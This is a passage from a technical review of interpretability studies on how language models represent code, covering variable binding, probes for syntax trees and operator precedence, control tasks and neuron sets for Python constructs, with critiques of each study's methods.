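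Wu and colleagues also searched the residual stream at the token on the right-hand side of each assignment for the directions that best predicted the digit on the right and the variable on the left. They found 10 directions for digits and 26 for names. Swapping only these directions between programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names. The right-hand token therefore carries the name from the other side of `=`, just as the `set()` token does in Gao and colleagues' circuit. The agreement is more convincing than either result alone because the two models differ in size, training data and task.

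Variable bindings are spread over the lines that create them, and the model retrieves the ones it needs. It doesn't appear to keep a complete table of variables in one place. Linear probes were used at the end of each line to recover the value of every variable so far. In the best layer, they recovered 30.87% of the assigned values and the whole table in 8.90% of cases. These results alone understate how well the model tracks variables, since it answers almost every query correctly.

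These experiments provide little evidence about how models represent assignment itself. Every line before the query is an assignment with `=` in second place, so the model could answer every question without using `=`. Because both runs of a program consist entirely of assignments, no swap between them could reveal a component that detects assignments.

A small experiment in *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) suggests that a model can learn which value goes with which name without syntactic markers such as `=`. Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on artificial code with assignments and additions. In one version of the code, they removed the frequent syntactic markers, which they say include `LET`, `=` and `;`, but kept the dependencies between variables. The model learned the dependencies sooner than it did with the markers present. They attribute this to common, easily predicted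 tokens, which they say dominate the early training signal and slow the learning of rarer, long-range relations.

### Variables in production models

Real programs have longer names, several kinds of binding and a great deal of other text between a definition and its use. Zhao and Du also studied two models trained on such code, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For each attention head, they measured how much attention goes from a use of a variable to the places that define it. A few heads account for most of it, in both Python and JavaScript. The researchers then hid one variable in a piece of code, as in `return a + <VAR>`, and scored the models on recovering it, with and without the eight strongest of these heads:

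| Model and language | All heads | Without the eight strongest | Without eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Removing the selected heads lowers the score more than removing random ones in every row. Zhao and Du describe the effect of random removal as minor, but for Llama on Python it lowers the score by 4 points, compared with 7 for the selected heads. The effects of removing the selected heads are also modest. Qwen still scores 0.853 on Python without its eight strongest heads, so most of its ability to choose the right variable must come from other heads or from clues such as the names themselves. Fine-tuning provides some further evidence that the selected heads matter. When Zhao and Du trained Llama to make these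 eight heads attend more strongly to the definitions, its Python score rose from 0.335 to 0.362, compared with 0.343 after ordinary fine-tuning.

These heads connect a variable's use to its definition, which need not be an assignment. In a function that ends with `return a + b`, both variables may well be parameters, which the function header introduces. A head that finds them is useful because it works regardless of which construct bound the variable.

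Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked at a more abstract property, namely the part that a variable plays in a program. They used a taxonomy of 11 roles from research on how people understand code. A *stepper* goes through predictable values, a *gatherer* accumulates data, and a *most-wanted holder* keeps the best value so far. Roles cut across constructs:

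```python
steps += 1
total += latest
best = max(best, latest)
if latest > best: best = latest
```

The first two lines both assign with `+=`, but `steps` is a stepper and `total` is a gatherer. In the last two lines, `best` has the same role even though the constructs differ. A probe that distinguishes roles must therefore detect something other than the statement type.

The team trained linear probes to detect variables' roles in five models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B. In a demanding test, they edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier given only the characters of the code. The probes did much worse as yes-or-no detectors, still detecting the role in 68% to 71% of the edited programs. The team also tried to change the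 role by adding or removing the probes' directions while a model wrote code, but this often broke the program. Among programs that still passed their tests, these directions were not clearly better than random ones at changing the role. The roles are therefore partly decodable, but it is doubtful that the models use these directions.

The probes ranked the pair correctly in 50% to 59% of cases with activations from the variable's own token, and in 79% to 92% with activations from the end of the statement. Guessing gives 50%. The construct should be just as hard to read at the variable's own token, since a line that begins with `total` might continue as an assignment, a method call or a comparison.

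### Declarations with a written type

In Java, a programmer introduces a variable with its type, as in `int x = 5;`. The word `int` gives the type and marks the line as a declaration. In Python, the type in `x = 5` has to be worked out from the right-hand side, and the line looks the same whether `x` is new or already exists. The Java version therefore gives an attention head a token from which it can copy the type. In Gao and colleagues' task, `set()` provides such a token, but `x = a + b` has none.

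In *Beyond Syntax* (2025), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo searched for attention heads that copy written types in three older models, LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They generated programs in Python, Java and Go, and selected heads that attend most strongly from a variable's name to its type in every example in all three languages. They found such heads in each model. In the paper's Python example, the type is also written out, as `int`.

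Word order suggests a link to the two-step lookup. Java puts a written type before the variable's name, while Go and Python annotations such as `x: int` put it after. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so in Go and Python the `x` that receives the type must be a later mention. Some earlier component would have to mark the type token with the right name, as the layer-4 head does in the sparse model. North and colleagues assume that earlier layers process each language's syntax, but they leave tracing those layers to future work.

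Next, they trained small neural networks to read the variable's type from the residual stream at its name. Trained on one language and tested on another, these probes were right in 72% to 100% of cases. The researchers then set the type-copying heads to zero and tested the same probes again. For probes tested on the language they had learned from, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
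|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.00 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

Across languages, accuracy fell to between 20% and 75%. North and colleagues write that the probes for Java and Go could still detect types in their own language, but this isn't true for Go in LLaMA 2. They wonder whether the models translate all code into something like Python internally, which would explain why losing these heads lowers performance most in Python. Word order is a simpler explanation for Java, though not for Go. In Java, the type comes directly before the name, so any head that attends to the previous token could supply it.

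The paper concludes that the models represent types independently of the programming language. The shared heads support this, but the probes support it less than they seem to. `int` is the same word in all three languages, so a probe that detects the copied word would transfer between them even if the model had no general concept of an integer. The study also does not test removing other heads for comparison. Its abstract lists function scope as a second subject, but the experiments cover only variable types, and the paper leaves scope to future work.

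The result for assignment again concerns what a line does to a variable. Even a perfect detector for `int x` would detect only declarations with a written type. Python's parser separates these from ordinary assignments, using an `AnnAssign` node for `x: int = 5` instead of `Assign`.

### Tasks in which the construct varies

These studies vary the value, type, role or location of a binding, and their positive results are about those properties. None of them compares an assignment with similar-looking code that isn't one, so whether models represent assignment itself as a construct remains untested.

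Three of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks come closest to testing whether a model represents assignments. In one, the model has to continue a variable's name with `==` if the line is an `if` statement and with `=` if it is an assignment. In another, it has to put a colon after `if x == True` and start a new line after `x = True`. In the third, it has to write `as` after opening a file in a `with` statement, but not after opening one in an assignment. This last contrast is close to ideal because `f = open(p)` and `with open(p) as f:` both bind `f` to a file but use different constructs. In all three tasks, however, the line's first word is enough to determine the answer, so a model can look for `if` or `with` and treat everything else as an assignment, without representing assignments as such. Gao and colleagues didn't interpret the circuits for these tasks by hand, but they have released the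 pruned versions.

Comparing `x = set()` with `f(x=set())` would remove the first word as a clue but add the open parenthesis as another. In Python, an `=` inside an open bracket is never an assignment, and one outside brackets nearly always is. A model could therefore classify almost every `=` correctly by tracking whether a bracket is open. A test could use the exceptions to distinguish a model that relies on this shortcut from one that represents assignment itself. In `lambda x=set(): x`, for instance, the `=` is outside any bracket but only gives a parameter its default value.

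## Recovering syntax trees and binary operations with probes

The experiments on assignments each track one property of a line, such as a variable's value or type. Other researchers have used probes to try to recover a program's whole syntax tree from a model's activations, including nodes like `BinOp` that have no token. Probes can show at most that the tree is decodable.

### Tree distance as squared length

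The method comes from work on English. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for parse trees in the geometry of a model's word vectors. Their *structural probe* is a single matrix $B$, the same for every sentence, such that for any two tokens $i$ and $j$

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j).$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, and $d_{\text{tree}}$ is the number of edges on the path between the two tokens in the tree. They found such matrices for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines. Connecting each word to the one closest to it gives an approximate parse tree. The accompanying article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, illustrates this.

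For code, take `a + b * c` and `(a + b) * c`. In the first, `b` and `c` are children of the same inner `BinOp`, so the path between them has two edges. The path from `a` to `b` has three: up to the outer `BinOp`, down to the inner one, and down to `b`. With the brackets, it is `a` and `b` that share a parent:

| Pair | `a + b * c` | `(a + b) * c` |
|---|---|---|
| `a` and `b` | 3 | 2 |
| `b` and `c` | 2 | 3 |
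| `a` and `c` | 3 | 3 |

Squared lengths can match these numbers exactly. Give every edge of the tree its own direction, with all directions perpendicular and of length one, and let $Bh$ for each token be the sum of the edges on the way down from the root. If $e$ is the edge between the two `BinOp` nodes, and $e_a$, $e_b$ and $e_c$ are the edges directly above the names, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\texttt{a + b * c}:&\quad Bh_a = e_a, & Bh_b &= e + e_b, & Bh_c &= e + e_c\\
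\texttt{(a + b) * c}:&\quad Bh_a = e + e_a, & Bh_b &= e + e_b, & Bh_c &= e_c
\end{aligned}$$

In the first expression, $Bh_b - Bh_c = e_b - e_c$ has squared length 2, and $Bh_a - Bh_b = e_a - e - e_b$ has squared length 3. The inner `BinOp` appears as the direction $e$, which `b` and `c` share and `a` lacks. Regrouping the expression moves $e$ from `c` to `a`. A probe could therefore detect a node without a token through a direction shared by the tokens inside it. Real programs have many more nodes, and the same matrix has to work for all of them, so the fit is only approximate.

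This probe can't recover every distance from a left-to-right model, however well the model parses. The distance between `a` and `b` is 3 in `a + b * c` and 2 in `a + b + c`, but the text up to `b` is the same in both. The activations $h_a$ and $h_b$ are therefore also the same, so no matrix can give the right distance for both expressions. BERT avoids the problem because it attends in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the last token of the expression is again the better place to probe.

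### Whole trees from code models

With two colleagues in Montreal, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022) adapted the structural probe to code in *AST-Probe*. Distances alone would leave the nodes unnamed, so they needed an encoding of the AST that includes labels. They first made each tree binary, adding unlabelled nodes wherever a node had more than two children. For every two neighbouring tokens, they then recorded the height of the lowest node that contains both, along with its label. (A separate list holds labels for nodes that consist of one token, such as a `break` statement.) With the node names of Python's own parser, two arithmetic expressions look like this:

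| Expression | Heights between neighbouring tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `a + b * c` | 4, 3, 2, 1 | `BinOp`, none, `BinOp`, none |
| `a * b + c` | 2, 1, 3, 1 | `BinOp`, none, `BinOp`, none |

To rebuild a tree, one cuts the expression at the largest number, then cuts each part the same way. In the second row, the largest number is between `b` and `+`, so the first cut separates `a * b` from the rest. The labels are identical in the two rows, so only the heights show how the operands group.

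The probe projects each activation onto a subspace, which in most experiments has 128 dimensions instead of the original 768. The squared distance between two neighbouring tokens in this subspace predicts the height. Ranking the heights correctly is enough to find the cuts. The probe predicts the label by comparing the difference between the two projections with a learned vector for each label.

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado trained the probe on 20,000 code snippets per language. They count a predicted node as correct only if its label, first token and last token all match the real tree. The scores combine precision and recall (F1), with 1 as the maximum, and come from each model's best layer:

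| Model | Trained on | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | code, documentation, data flow | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |
| CodeBERT | code, documentation | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| CodeT5 (encoder only) | code, documentation | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERTa | code, documentation | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| RoBERTa | English text | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | – | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |

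The last row gives the scores for a model with CodeBERT's trained embeddings and random weights in all later layers. The low scores show that the probe can't parse from token identities alone, so the trained layers must contribute a great deal.

It is less clear what the trained layers contribute, because RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, closes more than 80% of the gap between the random layers and GraphCodeBERT in all three languages. Perhaps training on English teaches a model something about brackets and phrases that carries over to code. Or perhaps any trained model preserves usable information about neighbouring tokens, which random layers scramble, and the probe learns to recover the syntax from it. Either way, only the last 5 to 7 points of F1 clearly depend on having learned from code.

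The scores peaked in the middle layers of every model. They were also highest with subspaces of 64 to 128 dimensions, and the researchers conclude from this that models store syntax compactly. The probe's design partly explains this result. The rows of its matrix $B$ must be perpendicular and of equal length, so at the full 768 dimensions $B$ can only rotate the activations, and the probe has to use raw distances. A matrix without this constraint could drop the unneeded dimensions.

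The researchers report no separate score for binary operations and leave it to future work to find out which parts of the tree the probe gets wrong, so the probe could do well or badly on `BinOp` and still average 0.75. The models are also small by later standards, and they all attend in both directions, so the results don't describe the left-to-right models behind today's code assistants.

### Attention between keywords and names

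Other work from the same period looked for the tree in attention weights. Wan and colleagues (2022) reported that attention in code models aligns with the AST, meaning that strong attention mostly connects tokens from the same small piece of the tree. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) attributed much of this result to counting only attention weights above 0.3, which excludes more than 99.5% of them. A token is nearly always syntactically related to the next one, so a head that attends only to adjacent tokens scores very well on precision. With a cutoff of 0.05, the best heads covered 30–40% of the syntactic relations between tokens and about half of the data-flow relations, which connect variables through which values pass.

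Anand and colleagues then divided the tokens into syntactic ones (keywords, operators and brackets) and identifiers. They conclude that models encode relations within each group but not between the groups. In one CodeBERT head, for instance, the `if` of `if ignore is None` attends to `is` but not to `ignore`. This would be a serious gap for binary operations, because `a + b` relates an operator to two identifiers.

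The attention evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers treated a head's attention as a graph and counted how many edges they would have to add or delete to turn it into the syntax graph. The cost rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when they included the relations with identifiers. Suppose that there are $N$ such relations and that attention contains a share $r$ of them. Including them adds $N(1-r)$ missing edges and removes $Nr$ edges that previously counted as superfluous, so the cost changes by

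$$N(1-r) - Nr = N(1-2r).$$

This is positive whenever $r$ is below one half. Even the best heads cover only 30–40% of all syntactic relations, so the cost would rise even if they covered both kinds equally well.

Anand and colleagues avoided trained probes when studying the hidden representations, because a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, and a more flexible classifier can learn the task itself. They instead used DirectProbe, which sorts training examples into clusters with one label each and checks whether new examples fall into the right cluster. If DirectProbe needs more clusters than there are labels, the encoding is not linear.

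The paper reports that this was so for all models, usually with about twice as many clusters as labels, but its table has exceptions. In four of the eight models listed, five clusters were enough for the five possible distances between a keyword and an identifier. Linear probes are therefore more promising than the paper suggests.

These distances are the part of the study most relevant to tokenless constructs. In `if x:`, the tree distance from `if` to `x` is 2. In `if x == y:`, it is 3, because a comparison node lies between them. A model that distinguishes the two has some trace of that node. In the last layers of GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, accuracy averaged over the five distances was 71% for pairs of a keyword and any token, and 61% for pairs of a keyword and an identifier. In three of the eight models, however, accuracy was higher for pairs with identifiers at most distances. One of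 these is CodeGen, with 57% for all pairs and 61% for pairs with identifiers. CodeGen is the only decoder-only model in the study, which makes it the most similar to models in use today.

CodeGen's low accuracy could also result from its left-to-right processing rather than a failure to represent syntax. When it processes the `x` in `if x == y:`, it has not yet processed `==`, so its activations for `if` and `x` are the same as in `if x:`. The distance between `if` and `x` in the syntax tree differs between the two statements, but no method could recover that difference from these activations. Anand and colleagues suggest that the failures could reflect a fundamental limitation of transformers on code. However, Allen-Zhu and Li were able to recover nodes that have no token of their own from small transformers, which is evidence against this.

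### What a high score can hide

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed what is now a standard test for whether a probe learns the task itself. The same probe is trained a second time, on random labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets a randomly drawn label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In code, `for` might always get label 7 and `x` label 31. The model could not have learned these labels in training, so the probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

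On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe assigned English words to their parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. On a control task with randomly assigned labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. When the task was to find each word's parent in the parse tree, a network did slightly better on random rules (93.0%) than on the real grammar (92.3%).

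Control tasks can also change conclusions about which layer of a model best represents syntax. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. *AST-Probe* ranks layers by score alone, though its comparison with random layers gives some protection against memorisation.

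Others have questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task memorises each word's label and guesses the most frequent label for new words. Language tasks are very different, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points less than on real parts of speech. It would have been the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although it was the best by the paper's other tests.

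A control task with random labels helps for some code constructs and not for others. Whether a token is a `break` statement depends almost entirely on the word, so a probe could nearly solve the real task by memorising a table of words and labels. It can't memorise whether `for` starts a loop or belongs to a comprehension, because the word is the same in both cases. But a highly selective probe may still rely on a shortcut in the context, such as an open bracket a few tokens earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is too strong for syntax, because the control task rules out memorisation but not shortcuts. Selectivity also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, which is another of the objections that *A Probe Direction Is a Property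 of Its Prompt* (2026) collects from the literature.

An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful second baseline. Its random attention heads still mix information from earlier tokens into each position, so a probe can use differences in context that the network never learned to encode.

### Near-perfect scores on newer models

Probes of newer code models mostly test a yes-or-no question about one construct. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to separate prompts that contain a construct from checker prompts, which contain only its keyword. For 24 constructs with keywords, accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at all 28 of the model's layers.

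Such a flat curve is suspicious, because if the model had to work out the construct step by step, a probe on the first layer would presumably do worse than one on the twentieth. Elsewhere, the study records activations at the last token of the prompt. If the probes also use that token, they may partly be distinguishing prompts that end in a loop body from prompts that end in a string or comment. Wilam gives no score for an untrained model here, so we can't tell how much of the 97.6% is due to training.

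*Calibrated concept profiles* supplies the missing baseline for another model, OpenCoder-1.5B, whose training checkpoints are public. Wilam trained probes to tell whether a token such as `for` has its grammatical role or appears elsewhere, for instance in a string, a comment or a name. This time the probes read the token itself. The test prompts contained variants of the construct that were absent from the training prompts, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, no better than guessing. These are the medians over 164 constructs for the residual stream:

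| | Untrained | After 4.19 billion tokens | After 83.9 billion | After 2,034 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Margin | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

For the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the untrained network's median was even higher, at 0.802, though this covers only 31 constructs. A linear probe also has more inputs there, since each block has 6,144 hidden units and the residual stream has 2,240 coordinates. Both medians are well above the 0.50 baseline suggested by shuffled labels. The contexts of the two kinds of prompt differ enough for an untrained network to separate many of them.

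Training raises the probes' accuracy from 0.653 to 0.998. Accuracy reaches that level after about 0.2% of the training text, which leaves almost no room for later improvement. At each trained checkpoint where Wilam ran the probes, at least 145 of the 164 constructs scored 0.99 or more, and the lowest score was 0.902. Accuracy therefore can't show which constructs the model represents better, or whether it continues to learn about them. The *margin*, a test prompt's distance from the probe's boundary, does change over training, but it is one number per construct, and it isn't obvious what a larger margin implies about the model.

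Even the early rise may not reflect constructs. Strings and comments begin with a quote or a `#`, which the model has already read when it reaches the token. A single direction for "inside a string or comment" would do much to separate the prompts for every construct. A harder test compares two grammatical roles of the same token, such as `for` in a loop and in a comprehension. On this test, the untrained model scored 0.68 to 0.75 and the trained ones 0.999 at the median, although Wilam doesn't make clear whether these are accuracies or areas under the curve. A general detector for strings can't explain this result, but other cues could, because a loop's `for` begins a statement and a comprehension's follows an expression inside a bracket.

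None of this evidence covers binary operations. *What, Where, and How* excludes them along with other constructs that lack a dedicated token. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, `BinOp` and `Assign` fail an entry check on the token to be read, so Wilam does not interpret their results.

### Which operation comes first

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 3.2-3B, a general language model, on arithmetic problems with three numbers and two operators, such as `2 + 3 * 3 =`. The problems vary in the order of the operators and the position of the brackets. The model solved 4,401 of the 8,547 problems, and the analysis uses only those. The grouping of the numbers corresponds to the nesting of `BinOp` nodes in code, though the prompts are arithmetic, not programs.

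They trained a linear probe on the first-layer activations at each operator to predict whether the model should carry out that operation first or second. The probe was right in 100% of test cases. They conclude from this and a visualisation of the same activations that the model encodes precedence linearly after the first attention block. They don't say whether the 100% is for activations before or after that block, and they report no results for a control task or an untrained model.

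A perfect score is also suspicious because the study's main dataset includes expressions of the forms `2*3+4` and `2*(3+4)`. The multiplication is calculated first in one and second in the other, but the text up to the multiplication sign is identical. A left-to-right model has the same activation there in both cases, so no probe could classify both correctly. Either the probe's prompts must have avoided such pairs, or the tokenizer must have merged `*(` into a single token, which would reveal the bracket. The paper's example of a pair to distinguish is `(2+3)*4` and `(2*3)+4`, where the operator inside the brackets comes first in both the text and the calculation. A probe that detects an open bracket would classify every such case correctly without any information about precedence.

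A better test would read the activation at the last number, where the model has seen both operators, and ask which two numbers belong together. The probe could learn from expressions without brackets and face brackets only in the test:

| | Expression | Second operator | Numbers that belong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | `a + b * c` | `*` | `b` and `c` |
| Training | `a * b + c` | `+` | `a` and `b` |
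| Test | `(a + b) * c` | `*` | `a` and `b` |
| Test | `a * (b + c)` | `+` | `b` and `c` |

A probe would score 100% on the test items if it had learned to decode the grouping, and 0% if it relied only on the second operator.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate result, such as the 9 in `2 + 3 * 3`. The probe worked well from the first layer on, which they take as evidence that the model encodes the calculation. But the probe could be doing much of the arithmetic itself. If an activation contains the two digits, a linear probe can add or subtract them exactly. It can also approximate their product, since a weighted sum of the two digits accounts for 88% of the variance in the product when all pairs of digits from 1 to 9 are equally common.

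Their interventions provide stronger evidence. Setting the first layer's attention output to zero made 95.7% of the answers wrong, though this removes the first exchange of information between tokens and would probably harm almost any task. In a more targeted experiment, they swapped individual coordinates between the two operators' activations to try to make the model calculate in the wrong order, so that `3 + 4 * 5` gives 35 instead of 23. For some expressions, swapping a subset of the coordinates made the wrong-order result the model's top answer.

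This suggests that the activations at the operators influence the order of calculation. But the researchers selected the coordinates for each expression by how much each one raised the score of the desired answer, and a search over thousands of coordinates may find some that raise the score of almost any number. A useful comparison would be to run the same search for 17, the correct answer if the two signs had changed places (`3 * 4 + 5`). If it reached 17 just as easily, the coordinates might encode the operators and not their precedence.

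## Extracting a set of neurons for each construct

A probe combines thousands of activations into one score, so it doesn't show which neurons respond to a construct. To identify these neurons, Wilam, in *CSP-Atlas*, ran one of the small sparse Python models from Gao and colleagues on thousands of generated programs and listed the neurons that are active whenever a given construct is present. A neuron here is one of the 2,048 coordinates of an MLP block's output. Wilam calls each list a circuit, but it doesn't include the connections that Gao and colleagues traced.

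### From prompts to neuron sets

The study covers 106 "concepts". Of these, 43 are AST node types, such as `For`, `Break` and `ListComp`. The other 63 are *builtins*, the functions, types and exceptions that Python programs can use without an import, such as `print`, `int` and `ValueError`. Each prompt is a short program that combines one node type with one builtin, for example a `for` loop that uses `range`. For every pair, a generator produced 50 programs with different variable names and different unrelated code before and after. About 40% of the programs have the construct at the top level, 30% inside a function and 30% inside a class method. Wilam discarded programs that the model predicted very badly.

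This gave 63,800 prompts, or 1,276 pairs. Wilam presents 1,276 as the product of 43 and 63, but that product is 2,709, so the study used fewer than half of the possible pairs. The Hugging Face card for the released data also gives 1,276. The data files store each pair under a name such as `AnnAssign__abs`, but the card has no list of the pairs or explanation of how Wilam chose them. Since 1,276 isn't a multiple of 43, the node types can't all have the same number of builtins; the average is about 30. The method keeps only neurons that are active with every builtin, so the criterion is stricter for node types with more builtins.

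The model reads each program once, and Wilam records the MLP output of all eight layers at the last token. Three steps then turn these numbers into a set of neurons for each layer:

1. **Threshold.** A neuron counts as active on a prompt if the absolute value of its output exceeds $\varepsilon$.
2. **Consistency.** For each pair, the method keeps the neurons that are active on at least a share $C$ of the 50 prompts.
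3. **Intersection.** For each node type, it keeps the neurons that pass step 2 with every builtin.

In symbols, let $m_i(x)$ be the output of neuron $i$ on prompt $x$, and let $x_{cbk}$ be the $k$-th prompt for construct $c$ and builtin $b$. The set for the construct is

$$A_c = \bigcap_{b}\;\Big\{\, i : \tfrac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|m_i(x_{cbk})| > \varepsilon\,\big] \ge C \Big\}.$$

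The intersection removes neurons that depend on a particular builtin. A neuron that responds to `range`, for instance, is left out of the set for `For` because it is inactive when the loop uses something else. For a builtin, Wilam intersects over node types instead.

Neurons that respond to the word `for` are still in $A$, because every `for` loop contains it. Wilam therefore applies the threshold and the consistency filter to the checker prompts too, which gives a second set, $B$. Besides strings, comments and longer names, the keyword can appear there as a dictionary key, as in `{"break": True}`, or in printed text. In each checker prompt, the tokenizer has to produce the keyword as a token. Only 24 node types and 34 builtins have a suitable keyword. Comparing $A$ and $B$ divides the neurons into three groups:

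| Name | Set | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-only | $A \setminus B$ | the construct, but not the keyword elsewhere |
| Shared | $A \cap B$ | both |
| Token-only | $B \setminus A$ | the keyword elsewhere, but not the construct |

The study's main measure is the *concept fraction*, the share of a construct's neurons that are concept-only:

$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

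### An example with eight neurons

Suppose a model has eight neurons and the prompts pair `break` with three builtins. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each neuron is active. All numbers are invented, and $C$ is 80%.

| Neuron | `break` with `print` | `break` with `len` | `break` with `range` | Checker prompts | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | shared |
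| 2 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 30 | concept-only |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 0 | concept-only |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | shared |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | token-only |
| 7 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 70 | none |
| 8 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 60 | concept-only |

Neuron 4 responds to `print`, so the intersection removes it. This leaves $A = \{1, 2, 3, 5, 8\}$ and $B = \{1, 5, 6\}$. Three of the five neurons in $A$ are concept-only, so the concept fraction is 60%.

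Neuron 8 is active on 60% of checker prompts but still counts as concept-only because that is below the cutoff $C$. Lowering $C$ loosens the definition of "active", which can change the concept fraction even though the model stays the same. At 50%, neurons 7 and 8 join $B$, neuron 7 also joins $A$, and the concept fraction drops to two in six, or 33%. At 20%, neuron 2 also joins $B$, and the fraction drops to one in six, or 17%.

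Neuron 1 is active on every prompt in the table. It may respond to the word `break` or to any Python code. The comparison can't distinguish these cases because all the prompts contain the word. Wilam describes the shared part of a set as token-driven, but it could include neurons whose activity doesn't depend on the token. Prompts with neither the construct nor the keyword would distinguish the two cases.

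The concept-only neurons are ambiguous too. Every `break` statement is inside a loop, while a checker prompt such as `x = 42 # break` contains no loop, so neurons 2 and 3 might respond to loops rather than to `break`. *CSP-Atlas* describes no control for this. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam tried to give both kinds of prompt the same surrounding constructs, but only partly succeeded. The planned maximum difference in how often a surrounding construct appeared was 15 percentage points. For each of eight statements that have a body, such as `for` and `with`, the largest difference was between 19 and 68 points. Wilam could correct for this afterwards in two cases. The correction had little effect on which `for` neurons the method selected, but it did change the selection for `with`.

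### Zeros in a sparse model

In a standard model with the GELU activation function, almost no activation is exactly zero, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Wilam argues that a threshold is more meaningful in this model, whose architecture he says was designed to make most of the MLP output exactly zero.

Gao and colleagues describe the model differently. Its MLP blocks do use GELU, but the main constraint is on the weights, and the zeros in the activations come from a separate function, AbsTopK. At each point where a component reads or writes, AbsTopK keeps the values with the largest magnitude, generally a quarter of them, and sets the rest to zero. Wilam is therefore right that most outputs are zero, because at most 512 of the 2,048 coordinates can be nonzero.

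But AbsTopK also zeroes neurons according to their rank, so a neuron can have the same value before AbsTopK on two prompts and still be zero on one of them because other neurons have larger values there. At Wilam's lowest threshold, 0.001, "active" means little more than "in the top quarter". Some concept-only neurons may be inactive on the checker prompts only because other neurons rank above them.

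The threshold also discards each neuron's sign and most of the information in its magnitude. If an output coordinate were positive for one kind of quote and negative for the other, like the quote-type neuron in the string-closing circuit, it would count as active for both. The bracket circuit encodes nesting depth in the size of a signal. Gao and colleagues also warn that some features in their models can't be reduced to on and off.

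### Results by threshold and layer

Wilam repeated the extraction with three values of $\varepsilon$ and three of $C$, and every concept kept at least one neuron at all nine settings. Wilam takes this as evidence of dedicated circuitry, since random sets would have shrunk to nothing. Random sets would indeed have shrunk, because if each neuron passed with each builtin independently with probability $q$, the expected number left after $m$ builtins would be $2048\,q^m$, or about $10^{-15}$ for $q = 1/4$ and $m = 30$. However, a neuron that is active on every program would also survive for every construct, so the surviving sets, though not random, may not be specific to a construct.

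The concept fractions are more informative. These are the means for the 24 node types and 34 builtins with checker prompts:

| $\varepsilon$ | $C$ | Node types | Builtins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 80% | 8.3% | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 20%, 50% or 80% | 8.5% | 1.5–1.6% | 5.3–5.7 |
| 0.5 | 20%, 50% or 80% | 9.8–9.9% | 0.3–0.5% | 20–33 |

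Every mean is below 10%, so on average over 90% of the neurons in a construct's set are also active when its keyword appears in a string or comment. Node types have higher fractions than builtins at every setting, by a factor of about 3 to 6 at the two lower thresholds, as Wilam writes in the main text, and 20 or more at the highest. The appendix gives a range of 4 to 9 for all nine settings, which doesn't match the table.

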